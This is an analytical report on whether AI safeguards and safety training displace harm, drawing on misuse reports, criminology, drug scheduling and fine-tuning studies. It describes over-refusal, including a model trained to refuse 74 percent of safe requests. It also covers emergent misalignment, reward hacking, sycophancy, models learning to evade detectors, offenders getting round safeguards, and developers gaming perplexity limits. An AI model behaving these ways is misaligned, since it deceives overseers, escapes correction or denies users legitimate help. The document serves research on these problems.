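Offenders evidently think the guarded models are good enough to justify the effort of getting past their safeguards. This suggests that the less guarded substitutes are still worse, but also that the safeguards sometimes fail. If developers fixed these failures, more offenders might switch to less guarded models.

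Using several models also doesn't show that a block caused a switch. Anthropic describes a network of more than 20 fake dating apps that divided its work among models, using Claude for conversations, another company's small model to suggest replies to its paid human workers, and an image model for portraits. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports a similar division, with attackers typically planning with ChatGPT and carrying out their plans with other models.

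Anthropic found no malicious use of its heavily guarded Claude Fable and Mythos models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Offenders may have avoided those models because of the safeguards. But Fable 5 returned to general access only on July 1, and the investigation covered activity up to August, so misuse had little time to appear.

All of this evidence overrepresents persistent people, because developers report on operators who return after three bans but not on people who give up after one refusal. Developers also cannot see anyone who runs an open-weight model at home. The first gap makes switching look more common than it is, the second makes it look less common, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

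### What crime prevention shows

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, because a better lock may only send a burglar next door. A typical evaluation counts crimes in three places: the target area, a buffer area around it, and a control area far enough away to be unaffected. In 2003, Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed a way to combine the counts, called the weighted displacement quotient:

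**WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)**

*A*, *B* and *C* are the numbers of crimes in the target, buffer and control areas, before (0) and after (1) the measure starts. Suppose crime falls from 100 to 60 in the target area, rises from 50 to 60 in the buffer area, and stays at 200 in the control area. The top of the fraction is 0.05 and the bottom is −0.20, so the quotient is −0.25. This means a quarter of the prevented crimes reappeared nearby, which corresponds to a *d* of 0.25. A value below −1 would mean displacement outweighed the benefit, and a positive value would mean the buffer area improved too.

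Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as locks, cameras and street lighting. The evaluations contained 574 checks for whether crime had moved, for instance to other places, times, targets or offenses. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the checks. In 27 percent, crime also fell where nobody had intervened, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Only 13 studies had enough data to compare displacement with the overall gain, and when crime moved, the displacement tended to be smaller than the gain.

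Later studies of policing mostly had similar results. Anthony Braga and colleagues (2019) reviewed 65 studies of extra policing in small high-crime areas. Crime fell noticeably in 62 of the studies' 78 tests, and nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. But in a very large experiment with the city of Bogotá, property crime seemed to move to nearby streets. Christopher Blattman and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,919 streets to extra patrols, better city services, both or neither. They could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2 or 3 percent, though they found some evidence that murder and rape fell across the city. The shift in property crime fits the condition about lasting demand, since a thief who wants money can get it on another street.

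A German example more closely resembles switching between AI risk domains. In 1980, West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet, so a thief who had not brought one risked being stopped at once. Pat Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and David Elliott (1989) found that motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to 54,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose by about 6,000 and bicycle thefts fell. Even if every additional car theft was displaced from motorcycles, *d* was only about 0.06. Many of the motorcycle thefts were presumably opportunistic, and stealing a car takes different skills.

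Account bans may produce a diffusion of benefits as well, because a ban stops everything the owner was doing with the account, while a classifier blocks only one request. For example, one Iranian account was used to compile information on US naval positions and, separately, to design software for domestic surveillance, and Anthropic's ban interrupted both.

The crime results are a much weaker guide to switching between models. A burglar has to travel to another neighborhood and learn its streets, but someone at a computer can reach every available model equally easily. *d* may therefore not be as low for AI models as it was for German motorcycle theft.

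### What drug scheduling shows

Illegal drug makers deliberately replace controlled substances with ones the law doesn't cover. Their customers' demand hardly changes, and they can look up which substances are covered. Before 2018, US authorities had to control most variants of the opioid fentanyl one at a time, while suppliers kept introducing new ones. In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily controlled the whole class, defined by chemical structure. Congress made this permanent in July 2025.

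The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that law enforcement encounters with these fentanyl-related substances had dropped by about 90 percent between the two years before the class control and the two years after it began. Some of the drop probably had other causes. China, a major source of the drugs, had controlled several variants in 2017 and controlled the whole class in May 2019.

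The class control did not reduce deaths. US overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl itself, rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to more than 70,000 in 2021. The rule was not to blame for the increase, but it targeted fentanyl's unlisted relatives and could do little to help people taking fentanyl, which was already a controlled drug.

Another family of opioids, the nitazenes, then spread. Chemists in Switzerland had developed them as painkillers in the 1950s, but none became an approved medicine. Their core structure differs from fentanyl's, so they fall outside the class definition, yet some are more potent than fentanyl. Isotonitazene appeared in the United States and Europe in 2019. The Drug Enforcement Administration controlled it in 2020 and seven more nitazenes in 2022, and others followed. In 2023, nitazenes were involved in nearly half of drug-related deaths in Estonia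 and over a quarter of those in Latvia.

The timing suggests that suppliers moved from controlled fentanyl variants to nitazenes, and many toxicologists give this explanation. The size of the effect is uncertain. In Europe, a heroin shortage may also have contributed, after the Taliban banned opium growing in Afghanistan in 2022. In the United States, fentanyl remained far more common than nitazenes.

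Many buyers did not know they were taking a nitazene. Suppliers had made the substitution, much as the biology platform's developer did for its scientists. A user who would give up after one refusal may therefore still end up with a model with weaker safeguards if a middleman profits from switching models. Such switching by middlemen is probably a better reason to expect displacement between AI models than anything in the crime studies.

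### Lawful users

A safeguard can also push away people who meant no harm. The clearest testimony comes from cybersecurity, where a defender often needs to attack a system to find out whether a flaw is real. In Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, says that inconsistent refusals are driving serious researchers to downloadable models such as the Chinese GLM, which they can run without anybody's approval. An unnamed researcher at a maker of smartphone components says that Anthropic's tools become nearly useless once they detect security work, unless the user belongs to its program for verified professionals.

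OpenAI has a similar program, and both companies relax some restrictions for approved users. According to Thompson, the answers remain unpredictable even there.

Some of the move to other models has nothing to do with refusals. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, also dislikes the verification programs, but his team uses local models to find and exploit flaws because it does not want sensitive discoveries to leak through a cloud service. Giuseppe Cali, another researcher, uses AI to understand code and build supporting tools, but looks for the flaws himself. Nobody in the article says how many people have switched, and people who sell security research have an interest in looser rules.

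In biology, the best evidence again comes from the platform that sent refused requests elsewhere. Its developer described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's blocks. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm, but they were using its models from countries where it does not allow access, so they are not a good guide to how ordinary university researchers behave. Since then, Anthropic has released Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biology questions that have both peaceful and dangerous uses. There seem to be no published figures on how many biologists have changed models as a result.

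When lawful users switch to other models, defenders among them may lose the help of a better model while some attackers continue to use it. Their switching also makes it harder to detect misuse that has moved to other models. If 990 of every 1,000 people who leave a guarded model are lawful users, researchers can learn almost nothing about the other ten from a rise in downloads of open-weight models.

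### How a study could measure displacement

A developer could measure displacement by introducing a safeguard in stages. Suppose it has built a new classifier to guard against fraud. It randomly divides countries into six groups and switches the classifier on in one more group each month. The groups that don't have it yet show what would have happened without it. The developer must run the same detectors in every country and for every category of misuse, starting before the first group gets the classifier. Otherwise, it could mistake better detection for an increase in misuse.

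Countries are better units than accounts because one person can hold many accounts. Using countries also lets other AI companies take part without identifying anyone, since each company only has to count fraud on its own models by country and month. Some cooperation already exists. For example, Anthropic found a Kenyan influence operation after a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender.

The researchers would first estimate how many harmful uses the guard had prevented. They would then estimate *d* and *r* for each alternative, multiply the two, and add up the results. The following figures are invented and assume 1,000 prevented uses.

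| What happened next | Uses | *d* | *r* | *d* × *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different harm, same model | 40 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Fraud with another company's model | 450 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Fraud without AI | 200 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| No further activity found | 310 | – | – | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | | **0.35** |

On these figures, 35 percent of the harm remains, and almost none of it has moved to another domain. But some of the 310 uses that seem to have stopped may have moved to open-weight models, where nobody could count them. If all of them had, and did as much harm there as before, the remaining share would be 0.35 + 0.31, or 66 percent, and the guard would still have removed about a third of the harm. Comparing victims' reported losses by country and month would provide a check, because those losses include fraud committed with any model or without one.

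The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers could have been a rough version of such a study if logging had stayed on, although contractors whose job includes asking dangerous questions would have been an unusual sample.

A developer could not responsibly delay a biological weapons safeguard in half the world to run an experiment. Serious misuse is also too rare for such an experiment to measure. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts, or about 69 a month. If 4 percent of their owners had moved to another domain, that would be about three people a month worldwide, too few to distinguish from chance. Fraud is common enough to study, but the results might not apply to weapons, where the few people who try may be much more determined.

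## Does suppressing a named failure or capability move it elsewhere in the model?

Developers also change the models themselves, by training out a fault such as deception or withholding a skill such as hacking. When a chemical is banned, people switch to a substitute because they still need something that does the same job. But a model has no fixed amount of misbehavior that must go somewhere, so a fault will appear elsewhere only if something in the training encourages it.

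Suppressing a named failure can move it elsewhere if training still rewards the tendency behind it. In training, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose human raters prefer agreeable answers, so a model learns to confirm users' factual mistakes. If the developer adds a test that penalizes this but the raters still reward agreeableness, the model may stop confirming wrong facts and start praising bad business plans instead.

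Suppressing one named harm can also reduce others, because a model does not have separate parameters for each kind of harm. If refusing to write malware and refusing to write hate speech depend partly on the same parameters, training a model only to refuse malware requests may also reduce hate speech.

To find out whether training has moved a fault elsewhere in the model, researchers have to test the same model before and after training, both on the target fault and on others. Displacement means that the training made an untargeted fault worse, not just that it failed to address one. Researchers also need to test harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything will pass any test for harmful answers.

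### Improvement on one test only

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do the work of alignment researchers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

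The score was based on how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each test:

**share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)**

Normally the agents had to improve a model on three to five tests of the same failure at once. To see whether that mattered, the researchers gave one team a single test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading. The team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score on that test. On two other tests of prompt injection, it closed 2.0 percent and −11.9 percent of the gap, meaning the model got worse on the second.

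The researchers then gave three teams one jailbreak test each. The median agent's best method closed 24 to 79 percent of the gap on its team's test, depending on the team. When the researchers ran each team's winning method on three tests the team had not trained on, the average change was close to zero.

These results mostly show a fault persisting where nobody measured it. The −11.9 percent might be a small displacement, but it comes from one method on one test. Even a fault on a developer's list can evidently survive if the developer tests for it in only one way.

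Training against several tests worked better. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. But the researchers had chosen these extra tests to probe the same mechanism. They note that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms, and a fix for one may not help with the other.

Released models have uneven safety scores too. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories of a safety test and below 70 in three others. It interprets this as overfitting, in which a model does well on cases like its training examples and poorly on new ones. Harder questions in the low-scoring categories could also explain the gap. The scores alone don't show whether training moved a fault. Determining that would require knowing what xAI trained on and how the model scored beforehand.

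### What the ten-failure study measured

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues tried to fix one failure at a time in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They checked that failure and three general abilities (knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions), but not the other nine failures. They acknowledge that a fix could have caused a different failure without affecting the score.

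Instruction following probably got worse. It declined in all ten experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each decline was within the margin of error, so the methods passed. But if the training had no real effect on this ability, the chance of ten declines out of ten would be roughly one in a thousand. The decline is a loss of ability rather than misconduct, and the agents had no reward for improving instruction following.

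The researchers also ran a search on two larger models, with twelve agents working on each for a week. This time they scored ten failures together, using simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. Compared with the original list, this one added self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance, among others, and left out power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

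| Trained versions of each model | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | 340 | 227 |
| Better on all ten failures | 116 | 141 |
| More willing to give harmful help, the most common setback | 135 | 51 |
| Flagged for clearly worsening any of the ten | 2 | 0 |
| Rejected for any reason | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for refusing harmless requests | 69 | 84 |

This is good evidence that a developer can reduce many failures together, but weaker evidence about what happens by default, because the scoring rewarded broad improvement and the rules excluded any version in which one of the ten failures clearly worsened. A developer who trains against three failures and ignores the other seven has neither protection. Even with both, 40 percent of the GLM versions became somewhat more likely to give harmful help, though the change was nearly always too small to distinguish from noise.

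The main downside was reduced helpfulness. The highest-scoring GLM version did better than the eventual winner on nine of the ten failures, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. If they had not measured such refusals, it would have looked like the week's best result.

In the joint runs, the researchers also checked for excessive refusal, incoherent text, signs that a model had recognized the test, and loss of general ability, but they did not look for kinds of misbehavior beyond the ten target failures. In their most striking result, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples and brought it close to the released model's alignment score. They caution that this result, too, covers only the ten failures they measured.

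### When a correction spreads

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, left some harms out of training on purpose. They took a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training, and trained it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed any harassment example that also involved weapons and any illegal-acts example that also involved misinformation.

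They made eight such models because they wrote the safe answers according to four sets of principles: consequentialism, Kantian duty, virtue ethics and subordination to humans. The narrowly trained models did significantly better than the original on a broad safety test and on the categories missing from their training, so the benefits spread to those categories rather than failures being displaced into them.

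Released models would probably gain less, because a model with no safety training has more room to improve. The principles that worked best with examples from every category did not always work best with narrow examples. A developer who compares methods only on listed harms may therefore choose one that generalizes poorly.

Spillover can also look larger than it is. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, a form of persuasion. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main list in 2025.

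| Share of requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Political manipulation: refused | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Three broader tests of harmful requests: answered unsafely | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Safe requests that sound dangerous: refused | 2% | 74% |

Training on one harm almost eliminated the others when measured on harmful requests alone, but the model also refused 185 of 250 safe requests, up from 5 before training. Much of the improvement may therefore be blanket refusal, which López-Ávila and colleagues say they can't separate from real improvement.

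They did make refusals more precise by adding pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless, and teaching the model to answer only the harmless one. On new pairs, refusals of harmless requests fell from 33 to 4 percent, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 92 to 88 percent.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, have better evidence that different harms share parameters. They took harmful requests with harmful answers and calculated *L*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would give that answer. A higher *L* means that the answer is less likely. They then gave each parameter *W* an importance score:

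***I* = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W***

Setting *W* to zero changes *L* by approximately −*I*. If *I* is strongly negative, removing the parameter makes the harmful answer less likely. The researchers removed the parameters with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They needed to remove only 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of all parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

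When the researchers chose the parameters using only examples of malware, the model also produced much less hate speech, adult content and help with physical harm. To keep the test fair, they left out examples that belonged to both categories, such as malware that steals personal data in the privacy test. The parameters for different harms overlapped substantially, but hardly any of them mattered for answering trivia questions.

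The altered models refused more questions, including some harmless ones about money. But harmful answers also fell sharply when the researchers disabled the models' ability to refuse, so refusal can't fully explain the drop. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the behavior, which suggests the knowledge was still in the models.

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that a model's refusals depend partly on a general harm signal and partly on components specific to each harm category. How far a correction for one category spreads to another probably depends on how much the two have in common.

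### When a fault spreads

A fault trained into a model in one domain can spread to others through shared parameters, just as a correction can. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of giving people bad code they had not asked for.

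*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) shows that training models with a grader that rewards wrong answers in a narrow area can be enough to make them broadly misaligned. The effect was stronger in models without safety training.

This suggests one way work on a listed failure could cause harm elsewhere. If a developer's test rewards answers that only look right, the model may learn to deceive in general. Training against a detector of bad behavior may similarly teach a model to evade the detector instead of behaving better. But these experiments used training to introduce faults, not remove them, so they do not show that fixing a listed failure has ever had this effect.

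*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to what a developer might do. The researchers trained two open models to stop refusing one category of request, then measured refusals in seven categories. The table shows five of those categories after the researchers removed refusals in one they called "safety", which consists of requests from general tests of harmful behavior.

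| Requests refused | Mistral, before | Mistral, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94% | 36.6% | 98% | 18.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 10% | 93% | 13% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 62% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 96.5% | 100% | 71% |
| Privacy | 28% | 9.5% | 32% | 25% |

Removing refusals on cybersecurity had a narrower effect. In Mistral, refusals on cybersecurity fell from 67 to 6 percent and those on safety from 94 to 64 percent, while those on bias and toxicity hardly changed. In Qwen, refusals on safety fell only from 98 to 91 percent.

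The researchers removed a safeguard rather than a fault, so this is not displacement. But it matters to developers who want to train a model for security professionals, because loosening the model's rules on hacking could also loosen its rules on unrelated harms. Mixing in examples of correct refusals from the other categories reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. When the researchers removed Mistral's safety refusals this way, the model still refused 69.5 percent of cybersecurity requests but only 56.5 percent of requests about bias.

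The names of harms don't make clear which ones are close enough to affect each other. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on bad responses from one subject and one type of task, then tested it on others. The fault spread easily to a new subject when the task stayed the same, such as from bad advice in one field to bad advice in another. It spread much less to a different task, even within a similar subject. Developers' lists divide misuse mostly by subject, such as biology or hacking, so testing each listed subject in turn may be a poor way to find where a fault has gone.

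### A possible case of displacement

The results that look most like displacement come from consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer however a question is asked. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven versions of it in 602 runs. They deliberately built faults into open models, then measured how much the training changed each one.

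In one version, the researchers record the model's answer to a plain question, then train it to give the same answer when the question includes a cue that would normally mislead it, such as the user's own wrong solution. Another version trains the model to match its internal activity on the plain question instead of its words. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often each fault appeared.

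| Fault built into the model | Matching answers | Matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani built each fault into separate models, and the models that became more sycophantic were the ones they had already made sycophantic. The table therefore can't show whether a model that lost one fault, such as reward hacking, gained another. Sycophancy probably grew because the models were trained on their own answers, which strengthens a fault that appears steadily in them. Reward hacking varied much more from answer to answer, which may be why it faded.

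Another measurement does compare the same models before and after training. Africa and Mani scored them on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model gives useful answers to harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. This harm grew even though the training did not target it.

Even this is weak evidence of displacement. The scores started so close to zero that they had little room to fall. Useless answers also score low on the test, so some of the models may have become better at answering rather than more willing to answer. The score rose in nearly every run, including many in which the target fault got worse, which looks more like a side effect of extra training than one fault replacing another. Whatever the cause, a developer who retests only the target fault would miss the increase, and Africa and Mani recommend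 a fresh search for dangerous behavior after any training of this kind.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability by leaving the relevant material out of its training data. This is especially attractive for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

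Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and compared the result with a version trained on everything. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
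| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The released model is still a far better hacking tool than Kimi K3.

General programming skill probably supplied much of the rest. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does, run experiments and fix its own mistakes, all of which good programmers do routinely. Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro much more training than K3, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent.

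However, strong general ability evidently does not always bring hacking ability with it. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain the gap. That would make sense if the other model had refused to answer questions about hacking.

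The filter may also have missed material useful for hacking. Bug reports, security patches and debugging guides explain how software fails, and few of them look like instructions for an attack. We can't tell from Moonshot's scores whether the hacking ability came from such material or from general skill. A better experiment would be to train several versions with increasingly strict filters and test each on hacking and ordinary programming. If hacking scores stayed high until programming scores fell too, general skill would be the likely source.

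Most of the ability remained, much as a shorter PFAS molecule keeps the bond that makes it both useful and persistent. None of this is displacement, because the ability did not move to a new area.

Filtering has worked better in biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats.

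The difference may come from the subject. Much of what the biology tests measured was specific knowledge, which a small model can't easily work out from the rest of its training. A model can build an attack on software, however, from skills every programmer needs. But the biology models were also far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters, and a more capable model might infer some of the missing facts. Even the small models could use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, so a filter offers less protection once a model can search the web.

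## What could replace or supplement a list of AI risk domains?

Developers and governments want to prevent severe harm of any kind, but nobody can test a model for "severe harm", so they use a short list of risk domains as a proxy. Most laws also rely on proxies, often for good reason. For example, drivers can follow "speed limit 55" more easily than "drive safely".

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the research institute LawAI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy term or measure. In 1967, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then built missiles that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they did not legally count as being in orbit.

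A short list of AI domains mostly fails by leaving things out, but a broader rule can fail by also covering a great deal that is harmless. For example, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to get information from a computer "without authorization". Read literally, that would cover hundreds of millions of Americans who share a password or check social media at work. Prosecutors charged people for breaking a website's terms of service before courts narrowed the law.

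### Searching for unlisted risks

The smallest change would be to keep the list and continually search for risks it omits. Testers would probe each model without a particular danger in mind, users and staff would report incidents, and the developer would follow a fixed procedure to decide whether a finding warrants a new domain.

Testing alone will miss rare problems. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 50,000 conversations. A team that tries 10,000 conversations before release has an 18 percent chance of seeing the behavior. If the released model handles ten million conversations a day, the behavior will occur about 200 times a day, and somebody may report it. But for a harm as severe as a biological attack, a report would come too late.

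Testers also tend to look for dangers they can already imagine. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial firms undergo. The stress tests done before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The EU Code requires signatories to report serious incidents as well as search for further risks. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not have come to light any sooner under these deadlines, because Anthropic did not yet know about it. The tip probably wasn't serious enough to report anyway.

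The definition of a serious incident may itself be misspecified. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act's definition is tailored to AI systems (finished products) rather than to the models inside them. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches count too. LawAI agrees, because reports are supposed to help identify systemic risks and reduce the gap between what companies know and what governments know.

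There is little public evidence that the Code's search for further risks has found any. It has added nothing to OpenAI's public list, and it did not lead xAI to block sexual images of real people in time. Google added manipulation, but the Code had already named that risk, so the addition is better evidence that a list influences companies than that searching is useful. Anthropic's reviews of its own records, which found the break-ins and the false police tip, seem to be the most productive searches so far.

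Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a law applies only once a model has shown a dangerous property, developers have an incentive not to look for such properties or disclose them. Outside evaluators would reduce this problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organizations, who would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and would report incidents.

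In chemical regulation, the closest counterpart is REACH's "equivalent level of concern" criterion, which brought n-hexane onto the Candidate List. But bisphenol S took almost nine years to get from the EU's evaluation queue to that list, so an AI version would need deadlines. After a credible finding, a developer might have three months to set a provisional threshold and a year to confirm it or publish reasons for dropping it. The main burden would be expert time, much of which would go to false alarms.

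### Triggers based on computing power

A rule can also apply to any sufficiently powerful model, whatever domain its risks might fall in. The usual measure of power is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Both laws combine the compute threshold with a list of harms. Removing the list would extend their strongest duties to harms that nobody has thought of yet.

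REACH similarly uses tonnage as a stand-in for exposure. Tonnage and compute are both easy to measure, and a company can predict them before it starts, but neither directly measures harm.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute is already a poor proxy. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI introduced o1, which learned to reason before answering through reinforcement learning and performs better when given more computing power while answering. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and programming but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

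An American law on music recording failed in much the same way. In 1992, Congress wrote detailed rules for digital audio recorders, expecting tape machines to become common in homes. The law's definition of a recording left out those stored on computer hard drives. A court later ruled that an early MP3 player was exempt because it copied music from a hard drive, and acknowledged that the ruling would "effectively eviscerate" the law.

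Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or training runs that failed and had to restart. They also question whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model. REACH has a similar gap, which lets many low-volume substitutes replace one well-studied chemical.

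As computing becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models. Regulators can raise it, but then they miss more of the small, efficient models.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure of what a model has learned rather than of how much computing went into it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported the idea, which is to use perplexity as a shared yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

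**loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ***

**perplexity = e^loss**

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better. OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text before any reinforcement learning.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior to a set standard. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked every leading developer to accept similar limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. But Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026)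 points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Perplexity has some advantages over compute. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, the model's perplexity does not change, so a perplexity limit would still apply. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who makes roughly this point and considers perplexity much better than compute alone.

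Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives the details.

The first drawback is that loss after pretraining does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models, using a general capability score. Lorica (2026) adds a comparison between GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

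| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A loss limit set between o3 and GPT-4.5 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's published figures also show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have blocked little except GPT-4.5. It would matter more now, because the same figures show pretraining improving quickly since GPT-5.3.

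The second drawback is that developers can raise a model's loss without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to some real words, but it could still be extremely capable.

In a subtler version, a developer could train a model with a perplexity of 8 to give a probability of one in a million to a chosen 1 percent of tokens. If those tokens were previously about as predictable as the rest, perplexity would rise to about 9, and the model could be nearly as useful as before. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably catch the worst ones, but a developer may also have honest reasons to change how its models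 divide text into tokens or what they learn to predict.

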